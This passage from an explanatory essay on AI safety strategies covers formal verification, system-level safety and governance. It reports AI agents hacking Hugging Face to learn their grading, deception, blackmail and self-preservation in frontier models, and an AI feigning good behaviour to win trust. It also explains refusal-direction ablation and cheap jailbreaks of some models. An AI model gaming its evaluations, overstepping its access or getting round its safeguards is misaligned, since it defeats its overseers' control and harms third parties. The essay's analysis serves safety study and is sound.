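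| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | A method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | The level 6 method, guided by internal states |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a figure for how much remains uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | A sound upper limit on the chance of failure, including full proof |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

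Dalrymple and colleagues hold that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The pump's verifier would be at level 9. Its specification is at level 3, and so is its world model if physiologists have audited it. Developers can mix levels within one system, for example by using a strict world model for the sensor and a looser one for the patient.

### When the world differs from the world model

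A proof that the pump is safe depends on its world model being accurate. Suppose the patient goes for a run, which makes the body more sensitive to insulin, and each unit now lowers glucose by 4 mmol/L. The dose of 1.5 units that passed the check could take a true level of 9 down to 3, which is dangerous, even though the verifier made no mistake.

The size of the problem is easy to work out. Let d be the proven limit on the chance of harm in the world model over a year of use. Let e be the total variation distance between the world model and reality, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two give to any single event. Harm is one such event, so

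P_real(harm) ≤ P_world model(harm) + e ≤ d + e

If d is one in a billion and e is one in a thousand, the limit on real harm is 0.001000001, or about one in a thousand. A proof a thousand times stronger would lower that limit only to 0.001000000001, while halving e would cut it almost in half. The guarantee is therefore hardly better than the world model. The true risk may be much lower than d + e, since many departures from the world model do no damage, but the proof can't show that.

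Errors also build up over time. The paper gives a simple case in which the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system that provably meets its specification over n steps will then meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The pump takes a reading 288 times a day, or 105,120 times a year. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for a year is only about 90 per cent. A 99.9 per cent guarantee would require an ε of about one in a hundred million. One remedy is to verify the system for a short period and require a new check before it continues, but a patient who wears the pump all year still faces the accumulated risk.

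The proof doesn't supply e or ε. Engineers have to estimate them by comparing the world model with real patients, so they still need tests, and rare errors in the model are as hard to find as rare accidents.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof by itself covers only symbols, and that the most worrying AI threats involve physical and biological systems too complicated to model precisely enough for a strong guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues had already granted part of this. They wrote that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that depends on facts about human cells that scientists have to learn by observation.

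Their main reply is to build the uncertainty into the world model. The model can include a range of ways a patient's body might respond or a person might choose, and the proof must then hold across the whole range. If the pump's designers allow for a drop of up to 4 mmol/L per unit, the largest dose that passes at a reading of 10 is 1.25 units, and the run is no longer dangerous.

A pump that never delivers insulin satisfies the rule about low glucose, but it would kill a patient with type 1 diabetes. The designers therefore add a second rule, that glucose must come down to 10 or below. At a reading of 10, the true level might be 11 and a unit of insulin might lower it by only 1, so the pump must give at least 1 unit. Under the original range, doses from 1 to about 1.67 units satisfy both rules. If the designers instead allow for a drop of up to 6 mmol/L per unit, the first rule permits at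 most 0.83 units and the second still requires at least 1, so no dose satisfies both.

The paper proposes that a trustworthy backup system then take over, which for a pump might mean a fixed low rate of insulin and an alarm. It also proposes monitoring the AI in use for signs that the world model is wrong, such as glucose falling faster than the range allows. Both measures can help, but doctors would still have to judge whether the backup is safe enough, and monitoring helps only if the warning comes before the harm.

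Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate world models must be possible. This reply is weaker, because the AI's knowledge could be in a form nobody can read, and an AI could do harm with one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan.

Finally, they reply that any safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is an advantage even when e is large. A doctor can read the assumptions in the pump's world model and object that they leave out exercise, but would have no list of assumptions to check if the only evidence were a good test score.

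When people can't write an adequate world model by hand, a machine has to learn one, and learned models are often confidently wrong in new situations. Bengio has worked on this problem for several years. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in response to evidence of deception and self-preservation in frontier models. He writes in *Introducing LawZero* (2025) that it aims to build a "Scientist AI" that is trustworthy and non-agentic, meaning it has no goals of its own to pursue. The Scientist AI was a research plan when LawZero launched.

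The version of the idea in the guaranteed safe AI paper relies on Bayes' rule. The AI doesn't settle on one theory T of how the world works. It spreads its credence over many theories according to the data D:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T)

Suppose the pump's data make one theory 99 per cent probable and another 1 per cent probable. Under the first, a certain dose does harm once in a million times. Under the second, this patient is unusually sensitive and the dose does harm one time in five. A controller that used only the first theory would put the risk at one in a million. Weighting both theories by their probabilities puts it at about one in 500, and a cautious designer would block the dose. The method fails if the true theory is not among those considered. Exact calculation is also usually impossible for large problems, so a neural network has to approximate the probabilities, and it can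 make errors.

### Writing down what counts as harm

The pump's specification is short because doctors agree on what low glucose is. Nobody has a comparable specification for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. If the rule is that the advice must not turn out to be harmful, the verifier has to predict what each user will do with it. If the rule is that the AI must not give advice it believes to be harmful, someone has to determine what the network believes, and no one knows how to do that reliably. People also disagree about whether borderline advice is harmful.

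Developers could use a substitute for harm that is easier to measure, such as the number of users who complain. The substitute may track harm well in ordinary use but stop tracking it once an AI tries to score well on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The better an AI is at finding ways to satisfy a rule, the more exact the rule has to be, so a specification that is good enough for today's model may be too loose for its successor.

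Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition of harm as a starting point. Each outcome has a value between 0 and 1, and the situation has a default value for what is normal. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some alternative would have led to a better one. Suppose steady glucose has a value of 1, fainting has a value of 0.4, and the default is 0.8. A dose of 2 units that makes the patient faint is then harmful if 1 unit would have kept glucose steady.

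The definition works only once somebody has chosen the default. For a patient whose glucose has run high for years, a designer could choose either the patient's usual state or good health. A pump that leaves the glucose high does harm only by the second standard, but a proof can be completed with either default. The paper describes applying the definition in a complex world model as "to put it mildly, a challenge".

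Narrower rules are more promising. An engineer can define a collision for a self-driving car without defining what it means for the camera software to recognize a pedestrian correctly. The paper's other examples include AI chips that provably work only in permitted places and DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a synthesizer would be valuable, but if its specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the proof doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

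The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is betting that researchers can find better definitions. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded it in 2026 with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to start it. They want AI to be "safe by design", by which they mean that designers state the safety properties in advance and achieve them with mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before deployment.

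Their argument comes from the history of cryptography. For centuries people invented ciphers, others broke them, and the inventors patched them. Then researchers worked out what security should mean. Goldwasser and Silvio Micali supplied one of the key definitions in the 1980s, which students now usually learn as a game. An attacker picks two messages, receives one of them in encrypted form, and guesses which it is. The attacker's advantage is

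|P(correct guess) − ½|

The scheme is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can get more than a negligible advantage. This condition covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, because it puts no limit on the attacker's method. Cryptographers could then prove that anyone who won the game could also solve a mathematical problem cryptographers believe is hard. According to RESI, inventions of this kind have withstood decades of attack and enormous increases in computing power.

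The cryptographic proofs still depend on the belief that the underlying problem is hard, and AI has begun to test such beliefs. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published AI-discovered findings about lattice cryptography, which relies on problems about grids of points in many dimensions and is a leading way to protect data from future quantum computers. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) wrote that the new quantum attack applies to certain structured lattices, would need astronomical resources to threaten systems in use, and leaves schemes based on unstructured lattices as strong as before. Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, welcomes such attacks because she thinks confidence should come from surviving scrutiny.

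Pimpale (2026) is less confident, and in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* calls the mathematical assumptions behind public-key encryption shaky. But even if he is right about some of them, cryptographers can usually move to longer keys or a different hard problem, as US authorities are now urging. Unlike a broken cipher, a superintelligence whose safety guarantee failed might resist being replaced.

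The comparison with cryptography is also limited because most of the harm that people fear from AI happens to bodies, institutions and minds. In the cryptographic game, the secret and the attack are both information, so harm can be defined entirely in mathematics. Even in cryptography, attackers have recovered keys by measuring how long a device takes to encrypt or how much power it draws, which the basic game leaves out. RESI's founders seem aware of this limit. Their possible research topics include incentives and legal mechanisms as well as cryptographic ones, and they say that technical success will also require influencing policy, regulation and enforcement. When they published the plan, they had not yet chosen the topics or leaders of their working groups.

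### What people have proved so far

Proofs about ordinary software are much further along. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system, which controls access to memory and hardware). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that formally verifying seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. Ammann notes that in a US military research programme, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

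In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even simple properties was very laborious, and expected AI to take over much of the work. They were right. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude wrote the proof in 11 days, largely on its own, in 13 million lines with 29,500 intermediate theorems.

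People can trust such a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a proof checker rejects any invalid step, so it doesn't matter if a language model makes things up while writing the proof. The checker is a small program that people can verify separately.

The following month Anthropic and the company Theorem applied the same ability to software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. According to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, the proofs total 180 million lines, or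 nearly 1.5 million per library on average.

Proof covers far more inputs than such tests can. The guarantees hold for every input under 64 megabytes, and there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million of those, too many for any computer to try.

The proofs show only that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. An image-decoding library could return the wrong picture every time and still meet this specification. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the proofs apply to 239 particular ways of calling the libraries, so a program that calls them differently has no guarantee. The proofs also assume a single thread of execution and a mathematical description of Linux and of a RISC-V chip.

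Most desktop computers and servers use x86 chips instead, which are harder to describe. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a machine-checked proof for a complete x86 program running on Linux. The proof covers the machine code itself, so it holds even if the compiler, which translates source code into machine code, has bugs.

A proof also depends on the hardware behaving as described. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads one row of a memory chip so often that bits flip in the next row. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents gives no protection against this attack. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. They suggest extending the proofs down to chips and sensors, which would remove some of these assumptions but add new ones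 about the materials.

None of these results is a proof about a language model. Claude wrote the proofs, but they cover other programs, and nobody has proved that Claude itself will refuse to help with a weapon or will not deceive its users. Making proofs easier to produce is not enough to close this gap, because there is no agreed formal version of "Claude does not deceive its users" for a machine to prove. Fermat's theorem, by contrast, fits on one line and mathematicians agree on what it means, so nothing remained to be done once a computer had verified the proof.

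Practitioners report a milder form of the same problem in ordinary software. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude translate one of the company's software kits into formal mathematics. A few short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus agree that the bugs were real, but deny that such a run shows the code is correct. They argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the assumptions and the level of detail. Their employer sells verification services, but Keles (2026), who is very optimistic about the technique, also warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that verified systems can still have bugs.

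*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that these limits make a proof meaningful, because people can inspect them. That holds only if somebody does inspect them. When the same AI writes the program, the specification and the proof, it can leave the same danger out of all three, and the checker will accept the result.

### Why Britain's programme changed course

The largest test of the guaranteed safe approach is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple launched it in 2024 to show that frontier AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an electricity grid, under mathematical guarantees. The programme also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies that an action is safe before allowing it.

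AI improved faster than Dalrymple expected. ARIA had planned to pay a team to train AI specially for the programme, but he cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million went instead to tools that let AI agents write proofs and people check them. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

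Dalrymple has since become the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann now directs it, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Her May 2026 plan starts with cybersecurity and later extends to physical systems, possibly including medical devices. The tools are fully funded, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

Ammann also gave up on the original timetable for the gatekeeper because international consensus on it had become less likely, a problem that AI's growing skill at proofs had not solved. Like any technical measure, a gatekeeper binds only the developers who install it. The 2024 paper had already noted that technical solutions are insufficient unless people implement them globally.

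Proofs could still make agreement easier. Dalrymple and colleagues compare them to the inspections that made several nuclear treaties possible, since rivals who distrust each other can check the same certificate. They also expect much of the cost to come at the start, in developing the specifications and methods, so later systems would be cheaper to verify and developers would have less reason to cut corners. But a valid certificate for one program doesn't show that a company is running that program. Ammann notes that a regulator or rival would need good reason to believe the proof applies to the system in use, and her programme still lists this as an open problem.

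## The view that safety is not a property of the AI model

Some people think the model is the wrong thing to examine, because the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Developers who train a model to behave well, and researchers who want to prove that it will, are both trying to make the model itself safe. McDermid and colleagues call work on the model "upstream" safety. It deals with questions such as whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Traditional safety engineers work "downstream". They assess a self-driving car under the conditions in which it will be driven, including the roads, speeds and weather.

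Three arguments support this view, and people often confuse them. The first is that a model lacks the information to tell good uses from bad ones. The second, made by safety engineers, is that accidents come from the way the parts of a system interact, even when each part works. The third is that an obedient AI is only as safe as the people who give it orders. Answering one argument may not answer the others. For example, an obedient model that knew everything about its user would be better at spotting fraud, but it would still obey a dictator who owned it.

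### What a model can't see

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the argument about missing information in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster emails people to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. In small tests, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails aimed at a particular person. But such an email may do no more than mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model never receives. A marketing department could ask for much the same email, so a model that refused every fraudster's request would also have to refuse the marketing department's.

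Making a model truthful doesn't stop people from using it to mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research that found true but misleading stories on social media put people off vaccines 50 times as much as false ones did. A propagandist could ask a truthful model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

A short calculation shows when refusal is worthwhile. Let p be the share of requests of some kind that serve a harmful purpose, h the harm that refusing one of them prevents, and b the benefit that an honest user loses when the model refuses. If the model can't tell the requests apart, refusing them all does more good than harm when

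p × h > (1 − p) × b

Suppose one in 1,000 requests for a persuasive email is for fraud, and the fraudulent request looks identical to the honest ones. Refusing them all is worthwhile only if refusing the fraudster prevents more than 999 times as much harm as an honest email does good. But it prevents very little harm, because the fraudster can write the email by hand. A more capable model would not change this calculation as long as the requests still look identical.

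Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied that safety is sometimes a model property. He thought the essay made important points, but argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or the setting around it. He considered choosing between them a matter of skill, and blanket statements against either unhelpful.

O'Keefe's reply fits sexual images of children, because no purpose makes them acceptable. That puts p at effectively 1, so a model needs no context to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor made this exception themselves. They had also listed intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that example when a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person consented. They still thought models should refuse all nudes, because b is small. The reply also fits detailed help with a biological weapon, because h could be a very large number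 of deaths even though p is tiny. It fits a model that pursues a goal nobody gave it too, since no user's hidden purpose is involved. Narayanan and Kapoor had aimed their essay mainly at misuse and thought their argument applied less strongly to other failures.

But they doubted that h was large for biology. They wrote that the information was already on the internet and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. This argument has not held up well. In Anthropic's trial, people with an unrestricted Claude Opus 4 drafted much better weapons plans than people with only the internet. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) adds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, which is one of the hard parts. A search engine therefore no longer gives help comparable to a model's, although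 practical obstacles remain, since every plan in Anthropic's trial still contained critical failures.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that developers could guarantee a model never helps bioterrorists only by making it refuse all bioengineering requests. Anthropic's filter for Fable 5 came close to blocking all such requests at launch, but the company soon narrowed it. A developer willing to accept some risk can therefore separate dangerous requests from useful ones better than the essay suggests.

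### How Narayanan and Kapoor developed the view

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue against supplying the missing context by giving the model more information about its user. A model with access to everyone's personal data would break a basic rule of computer security, that each program should have only the access it needs, and attackers could try to extract the data. They grant that alignment has made models less harmful and less biased, and that it slows down casual attackers. But they want the main defences to be outside the model, at later steps in an attack. For phishing, these are email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and staff training. For biological attacks, they are checks on people who buy dangerous materials.

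The essay is less convincing when it extends this to misalignment. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk. They argue that an organization would give an AI important decisions only after it had done well at less important ones, and that a system that took orders too literally would fail early. This works for a clumsy AI, but not for one that behaves well in order to win trust, the possibility Carlsmith raised about evidence from safe situations. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and expect better AI to help people detect it. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes their claim that people can manage the risk by controlling AI without aligning it.

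Their position has since become broader. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for instance from AI that automates AI research. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a nonprofit to study how society adapts to AI, and described alignment as one part of a "broad portfolio of defenses". They want resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become central. A portfolio that includes alignment is close to what O'Keefe had argued for.

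### Accidents in which the parts work

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety is a property of a whole system and that a part can be reliable without being safe. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that its legs had probably jolted as they unfolded, which made the sensors in them signal a landing. The software responded as designed and cut the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Each part worked, and engineers knew that the sensors could give a false signal, but nobody had made sure that the software would ignore it.

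The Boeing 737 MAX is a more complicated case. Boeing gave the plane larger engines than older 737s and mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose up at steep angles. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down. The plane had two sensors that measured its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

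In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought to raise it, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea. Another false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

MCAS did what its specification required, so even a valid machine-checked proof of the software would not have prevented the crash. A sensor did fail, which makes this example less clear-cut than the Mars lander, but airliners are supposed to survive a bad sensor. The same plane had the same fault the day before, and another crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor that moved the stabilizer and landed safely.

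Several decisions had made the fault so dangerous. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. It assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. It left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with approval from officials who did not know how powerful the software had become. Boeing also had a reason to play down the change, because it had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training.

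After the first crash, Boeing reminded pilots to switch off the stabilizer motor. The Ethiopian crew did so, but by then the plane was flying too fast for them to move the stabilizer by hand. Leveson would call it a mistake to look for the cause in the pilots' errors, because the design and the lack of training had created the situation they faced.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI. Dobbe lists four things that anyone or anything needs in order to control a process: a goal that includes the safety limits, the power to act, accurate feedback, and a correct model of the process. MCAS had the power to act but poor feedback, and the pilots' model of the plane left out MCAS.

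Dobbe's AI example is predictive policing, where software forecasts crime from past records. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 offences a month, and police detect 10 per cent of them in the first and 20 per cent in the second, where they send more patrols. The records then show twice as many offences in the second, 20 against 10. A model that predicts these records perfectly will rate the second as twice as dangerous, and police who follow it will send even more patrols there. The next records will seem to confirm the forecast. Dobbe argues that technical measures of fairness can't fix this by changing the model alone, and that designers must include the police and the source of the data in the system they analyse.

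In a 2023 opinion piece for AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Dobbe went further and called a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron. The 737 MAX doesn't support so strong a claim. Engineers had to study the whole system to find out what was wrong with MCAS, but they still had to fix MCAS itself. The repair included new training for pilots, but Boeing also changed the software so that MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once for each steep climb, and can't overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls.

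The wider view also needs a boundary. *Risk of What* proposes that safety engineers cover psychological harm from AI as well as physical harm, but not every systemic harm. A safety assessment that covered all of a technology's undesirable effects on society would have no clear end, and engineers' methods for identifying and measuring risks would be inadequate. Dobbe draws the boundary around conditions that designers can partly control and gives institutions responsibility for the rest. This is workable for one police force, but much harder for a general-purpose model with users all over the world.

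### Who broke into Hugging Face?

An incident in the summer of 2026 tested the systems argument in practice. Hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the AI safety community largely saw the incident as a crisis for alignment.

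OpenAI first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem, but now says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, reports that industry critics blame many such events on security lapses at the companies. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour could end up helping OpenAI defend itself. They want the inquiries by the US Senate, the Federal Trade Commission and several states to examine how managers designed the environment the agents ran in.

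Nguyen and colleagues are right about responsibility, since only people and companies can answer to a court. But that doesn't mean the model made no difference. Kutasov's team nearly eliminated blackmail and sabotage in its tests by changing only the training. A model's tendency to cheat is therefore partly a property of the model, while its ability to reach Hugging Face depends on the network around it. The two also interact, because a capable agent with a hard task may look for a way past the safeguards. Boeing's engineers did not have to consider that possibility with a faulty sensor.

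### Obedient AI in the wrong hands

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2024 that even if developers solved alignment, so that every model did what its user or developer intended, people could not call the result safe without a "social model", an account of who will use it and for what. Obedient AI will help a careless company build something dangerous. Tools that reveal how a model works help developers understand it, but also help them build the next one faster. Critch also argued that alignment research nearly always speeds up AI development, because companies quickly use its methods to sell products and help their own programmers. He did not think faster development was always bad, but he thought nobody could judge it from the technical work alone.

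David Krueger describes a related danger in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, which is that partial success at alignment may be riskier than failure. Companies have little reason to deploy an AI that hardly ever does what they want, but as alignment improves, the AI becomes useful enough to deploy widely before it is trustworthy. Krueger also doubts that full success would be enough. AI that obeys its developers would give them extreme power, and AI that obeys every user could lead to something like anarchy.

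One reader objected that Critch's conclusion depends on his definition. If alignment means only that an AI does what someone intends, then an obedient AI can cause a disaster even though alignment succeeded. Alignment in this narrower sense is still worth having, especially for someone who thinks AI is more likely to cause a disaster that nobody wanted than one that the wrong people ordered.

The disagreement is easier to see with numbers. Let m be the probability that AI causes a catastrophe nobody intended, and u the probability that, if it doesn't, people cause one with AI that obeys them. The total risk is

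m + (1 − m) × u

If m is 20 per cent and u is 10 per cent, the total is 28 per cent. Halving m lowers the total to 19 per cent, so alignment research is valuable even if it leaves u unchanged. But if the same research also raises u to 20 per cent, by making AI more useful to dangerous people, the total returns to 28 per cent. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Critch's argument does not refute the narrower definition of alignment, but that definition cannot be used to work out how much a given piece of research would raise u.

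Other readers suggested aligning AI with human flourishing instead of its user's wishes. This would protect people from a malicious user, but someone would have to define flourishing, and a powerful AI might then enforce that definition forever.

Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that safety is an unending task for institutions. Alignment is enough, he wrote, only if AI's combined effects on society cause no catastrophe and everyone who controls it is reliably benevolent and responsible. He compared AI to nuclear technology. Engineers have nearly solved the "alignment" of reactors and bombs, which produce power or explode when their operators want them to, but people remain in danger of nuclear war for political reasons. Casper wanted the field to prioritize governments' ability to regulate AI, openness and accountability, and preparation for disasters.

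A technical researcher replied that practically everyone he could think of in technical alignment also talks about governance and competition between developers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has gone further, moving to policy work after years on the mathematics of alignment. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak grants that technical means alone can't prevent AI from enabling mass surveillance or strengthening authoritarian governments. Even Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence sees a use for some kind of agreement.

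The same researcher compared alignment with the strictest biosafety laboratories, which are still worthwhile even though some scientists study dangerous viruses with weaker precautions. Somebody has to invent the precautions, and others have to get people to use them. Casper answered that he did not oppose alignment research. He was addressing the leading companies, which he thought focused on it more than its usefulness justified. He also thought it more likely than not that researchers were already good enough at alignment. The Hugging Face break-in, as OpenAI now explains it, is evidence that they are not.

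Another reader questioned whether the task is unending. If AI becomes much more intelligent than people, it may help them solve coordination problems that present institutions can't, so the dangerous period would last only a few decades. This is possible only if the AI of that period is already aligned and controlled by responsible people, so people would still need institutions to get through it.

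### Who decides what is safe

In a 2023 *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson asked who sets the aims of safety research. They noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in the young field of AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Governments were also starting to fund the field, but Lazar and Nelson considered its technical agenda inadequate. They argued that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies people and institutions along with the technology, could limit the dangers of AI.

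Experts can overlook people who are unlike themselves. According to a blog post from the Edinburgh Futures Institute, engineers designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, and women die in crashes at higher rates. Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, were less accurate on dark skin, so hospitals missed dangerously low levels in some patients during the Covid pandemic. Wider consultation might have led the designers to test on more kinds of people. The improvements would still have been technical, so these examples support changing who sets the requirements more than moving away from engineering.

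Singhal (2026) also argues, in *The Conscience Fallacy*, that the safety policies AI developers write for themselves can't show that a model's risk is acceptable to anyone else. An international standard defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, judged by the current values of society, but under these policies the company chooses the danger thresholds and decides which safeguards are sufficient. Singhal calls this security rather than safety, because it keeps the model within limits set by its owner. For example, experts may have good reasons for Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 for help with weapons plans, but the public did not choose it.

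### Other developers' models

Even if one model is safe by everyone's standards, an attacker can use another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test by the research group FAR.AI of how much an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers failed to do this with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but succeeded with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each.

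If n models are capable enough for an attack, and c₁ to c_n are the costs of getting past their safeguards, the attacker pays

c = min(c₁, …, c_n)

If the cheapest costs $300, c doesn't change when a rival raises its own cost from $10,000 to $1 million. The rival's safeguards matter only for attacks that the weaker models can't help with. The most capable model therefore needs the strongest protection, but only until the others catch up.

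For open-weight models, c can be close to zero. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, or vector. Researchers found in 2024 that in many models refusal depends largely on a single direction among these vectors. They located it by comparing the model's average response to harmful requests with its average response to harmless ones. If r is a vector of length 1 in that direction and W is one of the model's matrices of parameters, the change

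W_new = W − r rᵀ W

removes that matrix's contribution to refusal. Applying it throughout the model takes a few minutes on an ordinary graphics card. By September 2025 people had uploaded thousands of models with their refusals removed to Hugging Face, and users had downloaded them tens of millions of times.

*10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* found that open-weight and proprietary models were generally similar in safety, except that open-weight models were notably worse on biology. But an attacker can remove the refusals behind an open-weight model's good score. Filtering the training data, as in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, is a better defence, since removing refusals doesn't supply knowledge the model never learned. Filtering suits biology better than hacking, because the skills used to repair software also help an attacker break it. In *Claude Mythos and misguided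 open-weight fearmongering*, Nathan Lambert, who thinks many fears about open models are overblown, notes that developers can substantially improve a model's coding with public data.

Rules for developers are also hard to apply to open-weight models. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that a US bill would require companies to be able to shut down their models but exempts open-weight ones, because nobody can switch off copies on other people's computers.

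AISI puts the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan put it at no more than a few months, and conclude that governments can't keep dangerous capabilities scarce for long. Limits on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, whereas the main techniques for building AI are widely known. A government would have to license models and restrict what researchers publish to enforce similar limits on AI. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also argues that restricting access concentrates power in a few companies and distracts from protecting vital computer systems.

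Kapoor and Narayanan would put the effort into resilience: finding and fixing weaknesses in the computers of hospitals, schools and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures work whichever model an attacker uses, and some work against attackers who use no AI at all. They are mostly technical, but thousands of organizations have to adopt them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that legislators must also provide money and agencies must cooperate, which the US federal government has done poorly. They accept that holding back a new model for a while can give defenders time to prepare. By AISI's figures, a hospital may have four to eight months between when a closed model can first break into its systems and when anyone can download a model that will do so without refusing.

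## The view that capability should wait until safety is shown

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a developer might hold back a finished model for a while so that defenders can prepare. Others want the wait to come before anyone trains the model. They think developers shouldn't make AI more capable until somebody has shown that the result will be safe, but they disagree about how much has to stop in the meantime and who has to be convinced.

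Some want to prohibit superintelligence until the world meets certain conditions. Others would set capability thresholds that developers could cross only after demonstrating their safeguards. A third group favours pacing, or slowing progress enough for safety work to keep up.

### Prohibition

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Superintelligence Statement in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

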